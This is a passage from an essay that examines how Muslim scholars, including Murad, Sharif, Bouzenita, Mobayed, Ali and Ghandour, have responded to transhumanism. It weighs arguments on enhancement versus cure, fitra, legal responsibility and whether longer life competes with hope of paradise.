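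Critics of enhancement cited by Pew Research Center also worry about contempt, fearing that enhanced people may lack empathy for those who refuse the technology or cannot afford it. Transhumanists' stated values oppose this. Bostrom's list of them, quoted in Jackson's *Blurring the Boundaries* (2020), includes wide access, individual choice and respect for a diversity of religious creeds. However, most enhanced people would not be transhumanists but people whose parents had paid for an enhancement, and there is no reason to think they would hold these values. In his 2021 talk, Murad was fairly hopeful about prejudice. He noted that the cathedral at Santiago now puts flowers in front of the severed Muslim heads beneath its statue of St James, and he thought friendship was usually the best remedy.

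### Cure and enhancement

Medicine alters nature too, so an argument from nature needs a line between curing people and enhancing them. Murad doesn't draw one in the podcast interview, the 2021 talk or the sentence quoted from his lecture on transhumanism. He plainly doesn't want to give up medicine, and he admits that people cannot go back to the Stone Age. Volk and Atkinson (2013) estimated from studies of hunter-gatherers that nearly half of the children in those societies died before adulthood.

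Scripture does not settle the matter for him. Qur'an 30:30, the verse that mentions fitra, says there is "no alteration in the creation of God". Harvey explains that commentators have read this as either a fact or a command. If it is a fact, nobody can alter the fitra, with gene editing or anything else. If it is a command, people must not abandon or corrupt the right religion. In another verse (4:119), the devil promises to make people slit the ears of cattle and change God's creation, which is closer to engineering. Yet the Prophet called circumcision part of the fitra, and Abraham is said to have circumcised himself with an adze when he was over eighty. Baharudin, Yusoff and Waipin (2025), in *Peningkatan Teknologi dalam Era Transhumanisme Menurut Perspektif Islam*, object to enhancement because God made humans as his best creation. But children with cystic fibrosis are also part of that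 creation, and doctors treat them.

Murad often speaks of what is normal for human beings, so he might say that a cure restores normal function and an enhancement exceeds it. That distinction would permit insulin and rule out creating a generation of superhumans. It works less well for prevention. About one in forty African Americans carries a gene variant that keeps cholesterol low, and Cohen and colleagues (2006) found that carriers had 88% less coronary heart disease. If doctors gave an embryo that variant, the child would be healthier than normal, but only in a way that some people already are by nature. Treating ageing is even harder to classify, because ageing is normal but causes most of the diseases doctors try to cure.

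The milk and wine suggest a different test, based on how far people have processed a thing. By that standard, insulin from engineered bacteria looks worse than tobacco. Most Stone Age adults could not digest fresh milk, and the ability spread only after people began to keep animals. In Arabia it spread through a mutation that geneticists associate with camel herding. This does not refute Murad, who is using milk as a symbol, but it does mean that human bodies have already changed to suit a human invention.

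His remarks on fasting suggest a more promising argument. After a few hours without food, he says, people become weak and grouchy and realise they depend on God, which breaks their pride. He could object to any technology people want in order to feel that they depend on nobody. This objection would rest on fitra in the narrower sense, as an inborn openness to God, and would need no claims about Stone Age brains. It would not separate cures from enhancements, though. Someone who recovers from cancer may become proud, and someone else may want a better memory to learn the Qur'an by heart.

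## How Muslims received the talks

The fullest known response to Murad's prediction about Muslims refusing enhancement is the 2021 blog post that quotes it. The blogger gives his name as Surkheel Sharif in *About Me* and signed *About the Blog* (2012) as Surkheel Abu Aaliyah. He grew up in London, gave up a degree in astrophysics, turned to the Islamic sciences in the late 1980s and now directs the Jawziyyah Institute.

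On The Humble I, Sharif connects the prediction to a fear raised by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), Harari wrote that if the rich could buy longer lives and better brains, humankind might split into "biological castes". Sharif thinks that gap would narrow as the treatments became cheaper, and a wider gap would then open between the enhanced majority and the Muslims who had refused. This improves on Murad's version because it explains how refusal, rather than poverty, could set Muslims apart. But Muslims would also be able to afford enhancement by then, and Sharif's only reason for expecting them to refuse it is that their faith obliges them to conserve what God revealed.

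He leaves the legal limit to jurists. He suspects most of them will forbid whatever fundamentally alters the human form or "essential Adamic nature", though he expects them to argue about where that begins. He asks whether a Muslim may switch off the genes that cause ageing, but doesn't answer. He also doesn't contrast the resurrection with the hope of living longer, so his readers would have encountered Murad as a critic of enhancement rather than as someone comparing two eschatologies.

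### Who else was listening

Anke Iman Bouzenita, a professor of Islamic studies at Sultan Qaboos University in Oman, gives Murad much more credit. In *Transhumanism – Old Challenges in a New Garb?* (2024), she says he seems to have started the Muslim discussion of transhumanism in the West with a lecture in 2012. She also quotes a second passage from the lecture, in which Murad argued that "traditional humanity" now faced "a really unprecedented ability to edit our species so that something else emerges", and that this, not a clash between Islam and the West, was the most pressing issue.

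Bouzenita's footnote dates the video to 2018, the year she watched it, so the lecture was online at least three years before Sharif wrote. If the talk itself dates from 2012, Murad gave it six years before the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies. Bouzenita's claim that Murad came first is doubtful, because she also discusses a chapter on extreme longevity that Aisha Musa published in 2009. The two surviving passages from the lecture are about redesigning the species and don't mention death.

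In *Immortality on Earth?*, Tamim Mobayed also cites Murad's 2010 talk "Our Role" to show that Islam does not deny the body. Muslims wash it, feed it well, and wash it again after death. Mobayed uses this to preempt the misunderstanding that Muslims who object to transhumanism do so because they despise the body.

There is little other evidence of how Muslims received the talks. IbnMaghrebi shared the lecture in an online thread. The host of The Thinking Muslim told Murad that he often listened to his lectures, but he said this while asking about consumer society. Searches turned up no published review of the transhumanism lecture and no rebuttal.

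A few writers and broadcasters took up Murad's ideas, but their responses do not measure Muslim opinion, and most Muslims may never have heard of transhumanism. Bouzenita (2018), in *The Most Dangerous Idea*, looked for Muslim contributions on the subject and found only a few, all by people living in Western countries. She even had trouble translating the word "transhumanism" into Arabic.

### The critics closest to him

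Mobayed's paper compares transhumanist and Islamic eschatology, which the surviving pieces of Murad's lecture do not. Following the American legal scholar Steven Goldberg, Mobayed calls transhumanism an "alternative religious worldview". Goldberg had asked whether public schools in the United States could teach transhumanism, given the ban on requiring pupils to study a particular religion. He thought it resembled a religion because it addresses ultimate questions and offers a comprehensive view of how people should be. Mobayed argues that success for a Muslim means leaving this life having done good and repented, and that only someone who has taken the afterlife "out of the equation" would think a much longer life worth pursuing.

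That last step is too strong, because someone who expects to be judged has a reason to want more time. In a well-known saying, the Prophet said that the best people are those who live long and do good. In another, he told Muslims not to wish for death, because a good person may do more good and a sinner may repent. Al-Ghazali's warning about putting off repentance still applies, but extra centuries would also give people more chances to repent.

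Mobayed does more than Murad to separate cure from enhancement. The Prophet told a companion who had lost his nose in battle to get a gold one, and contemporary scholars allow laser eye surgery. In Mobayed's view, such procedures correct something that has gone wrong, whereas transhumanists want to improve a healthy body. His evidence that improvement is dangerous is poor. He relies on studies linking genetically modified food to various illnesses, but the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that such food was riskier to eat than conventional food.

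He also leaves room for an "Islamic transhumanism", by which he mainly means sharpening one's perception through the remembrance of God. Bouzenita dislikes even this accommodation. She thinks Muslims who borrow the name help make the ideology acceptable, and she criticises several other writers for looking for common ground. Yet she agrees with the theologian Hureyre Kam, who reviewed the literature and concluded that most Muslim scholars oppose transhumanism outright.

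In her 2018 article, Bouzenita based her opposition partly on the doctrine that God fixes each lifespan and nobody can lengthen or shorten it. This argument proves less than she intends, because a believer who sees cures as part of God's decree could see a treatment that let someone live to 300 the same way.

By 2024 Bouzenita was calling transhumanism a "substitute religion" without the Creator, in which technology is the saviour. This is close to the replacement argument that can be drawn from Murad's interview. But she also complains that transhumanists never ask what life is for or what happens after death, while Goldberg thought they did address such questions. Whether transhumanism is a rival to religion depends on who is right. If Bouzenita is right, it distracts people from the questions that religion answers without offering a competing answer.

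Asif Adnan, a doctoral student at the International Islamic University Malaysia, uses a harsher term, "techno-jahiliyyah", in an article published by the university's press. *Jahiliyya* is the Muslim name for the age of ignorance before Islam, and the Egyptian Islamist Sayyid Qutb applied it to modern societies. Adnan means an unwavering faith in science and technology as the only means of salvation. Such a faith would compete with Islam, but the term does not describe a practising Muslim who takes a drug against ageing.

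Bouzenita is less confident than Murad that Muslims will refuse transhumanism. She finds it easy to refute, but worries that companies will spread its devices through the Muslim world before Muslims have an ethical and legal framework for judging them. People could adopt the products one at a time without accepting the philosophy. This is a serious objection to Murad's prediction, because that is how many people, including Muslims, acquired the phones he complains about.

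### Enhancement and legal responsibility

Sharif leaves the question to jurists, who have concepts for it. Bouzenita explains that Islamic law recognises two kinds of legal capacity (*ahliyya*). Everyone has the capacity for rights by being human, and neither illness nor drunkenness reduces it. The capacity to act and be held accountable varies with a person's development and soundness of mind. Serdar Kurnaz, a professor of Islamic law at Humboldt University in Berlin, discussed at a seminar how transhumanist ideals challenge such concepts, along with bodily integrity and ritual worship. *The Enhanced "Transhuman Muslim"*, from CILE, a research centre for Islamic law and ethics in Qatar, describes the seminar. Nothing found so far connects Kurnaz with Murad's talks.

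The legal question matters for eschatology because God judges people on their own deeds. A man with an implant that removes his craving for alcohol at least chose the implant, so a jurist could credit him with the decision. Mobayed raises a harder case by asking whether it would be forbidden to alter someone's genes to make them less likely to lie. If parents did this to an embryo, the edit would threaten the child's responsibility only if it made lying impossible or nearly so. The child wouldn't have chosen the edit, so one might doubt that the resulting honesty deserved a reward, but people already inherit different temperaments, and Muslims don't usually think a naturally calm man's patience is worthless.

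Some transhumanists hope for descendants who would no longer clearly be human, which raises another problem for rights that people hold by being human. Islamic tradition has a partial precedent in the jinn, who are invisible and not human but whom God also commands and judges. If jinn must answer for what they do, posthumans presumably would too, so altering the species would not exempt anyone from the judgement.

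### Whose project is it?

Roy Jackson, a philosopher of religion at the University of Gloucestershire, wants Islam to help shape transhumanism. He objects to what he calls "secular transhumanism", whose advocates shut religion out of the debate. In a post for his publisher, he says the Islamic tradition can contribute its philosophy, poetry and science as well as its scriptures, along with warnings about what losing our humanity would mean. In his book *Muslim and Supermuslim* (2020), he drafts principles for a future Muslim Transhumanist Association, including work towards eliminating injustice and death. He finds a model in the poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal (1877–1938), who wrote of a self that keeps growing towards the Perfect Human, an old Sufi ideal.

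Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University, answered Jackson in *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* (2024). Ali argues that for Sufis the Perfect Human remains finite and reaches perfection through an inward change, so Jackson has given an old name to a different goal. When Jackson writes that "we want Islam to be taken seriously", Ali asks who "we" are and who, if not transhumanists, they want to take Islam seriously. He sees Jackson's project as a form of assimilation into a Western and white movement, and cites a 2013 survey in which 85% of transhumanists described themselves as white.

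The survey shows who had joined the movement, which is weak evidence about what the technology would do. Muslims in Baghdad once adopted Greek medicine and logic without becoming Greek. Ali's stronger argument is that Europeans who once classed other peoples as less than human could keep their higher rank by becoming more than human themselves. That would explain the contempt Murad predicts, though Ali does not cite him. Ali regards a clash of civilisations as an unfortunate reality, whereas Murad, in the passage Bouzenita quotes, set that idea aside and spoke of traditional humanity as a whole, which would include many Christians and Hindus.

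Jackson also predicts the opposite of what Murad does. In a passage that Ali quotes, Jackson expects few people to refuse enhancement, because they would be "effectively signing their death warrant". Murad was talking about parents who decline to make their children cleverer or stronger. Parents would find it much harder to refuse if refusing meant watching a child grow old and die among people who did neither.

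### Allies or competitors

Ali Ghandour, a Muslim theologian at the University of Hamburg, makes the most developed case for treating transhumanist and Islamic hopes as allies. He responds to Mobayed and Bouzenita but does not cite Murad. He first objects that such critics present one opinion as "the Islamic view". For example, they quote the verse about God creating man in the best stature (Qur'an 95:4) against enhancement, but Ghandour shows that early commentators disagreed about its meaning. Some thought it referred to one particular man, while others took the "best stature" to mean youth and strength, and the fall to "the lowest of the low" in the next verse to mean old age. On the latter reading, trying to slow ageing does not insult God's design, because it resists the decline into old age.

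Muslims also disagreed about the soul. Ghandour cites al-Baqillani (d. 1013), a leading Sunni theologian who held that the soul is only the attribute of life in a body, and the earlier Abu Bakr al-Asamm, who denied that people have souls at all. This disagreement weakens Bouzenita's argument that transhumanists go wrong by denying the eternal soul, although Bouzenita admits in a footnote that scholars dispute its nature. It hardly affects Murad's position, because he told his guests in 2018 that Muslims had never agreed on the matter. Al-Baqillani would not necessarily have welcomed transhumanism either. He believed that God would raise the dead, and without a separate soul to survive in the meantime, a person's whole future depended on that act.

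Ghandour's main argument is that Muslims are inconsistent when they condemn scientists for pursuing things that Muslims themselves admire and desire. In one saying of the Prophet, a caller tells the people of paradise that they will never fall ill, die or grow old. In another, paradise has a market where people can take on whatever appearance they like. Noah lived for centuries, and many scholars have believed that the mysterious figure al-Khidr is still alive. Ghandour knows of no text that forbids trying to achieve on earth what believers hope for in paradise.

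Murad could reply by using Ghandour's own theory against him. Ghandour reads the accounts of paradise as myths, onto which people projected wishes they could not fulfil. He notes that milk and honey, once signs of heavenly abundance, are now in every shop. But if paradise is a projection of unmet wishes, then each wish that technology fulfils diminishes it, and a cure for ageing would diminish it greatly. Hope in technology would then compete with hope for paradise, and would be winning. Bouzenita wrote in 2018 that radical transhumanism could not gain ground while Muslims took paradise and hell to be realities rather than metaphors. The justice Muslims expect at the judgement also has to be real, because a story that expresses a longing for justice does nothing for a murdered child.

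Ghandour's best answer would be to give up the projection theory and keep his other argument, that a long life changes nothing about the judgement. He supports it with a verse (2:96) about people who would like to live a thousand years, which would not save them from punishment. He also accepts that everyone will die, so he can consistently defend a very long life but not literal immortality. A Muslim who believes in a real resurrection can want such a life without contradiction. Murad has taught that Islam gives the body its due, so he can't easily call that wish unworthy.

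The verse supports Ghandour less than he suggests. It begins by describing these people as the greediest of all for life. Two verses earlier, God challenges them to wish for death if they are sure of the hereafter, then says they never will because of what they have done. Their longing for a thousand years comes from dread of the judgement. This is the best scriptural support for treating the two hopes as competitors, but Murad does not use it in any of the known talks. Even so, the passage is about people who want a long life in order to put off meeting God, and it does not condemn someone who wants more years in which to do good.

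So although both hopes appeal to the same desire, whether they compete depends on why a person wants to live. Experience so far favours Ghandour. Life expectancy in Saudi Arabia rose from under 50 in 1960 to over 75 today, and people there did not stop professing belief in the resurrection. But they still expected to grow old and die, and nobody knows what they would have believed otherwise.
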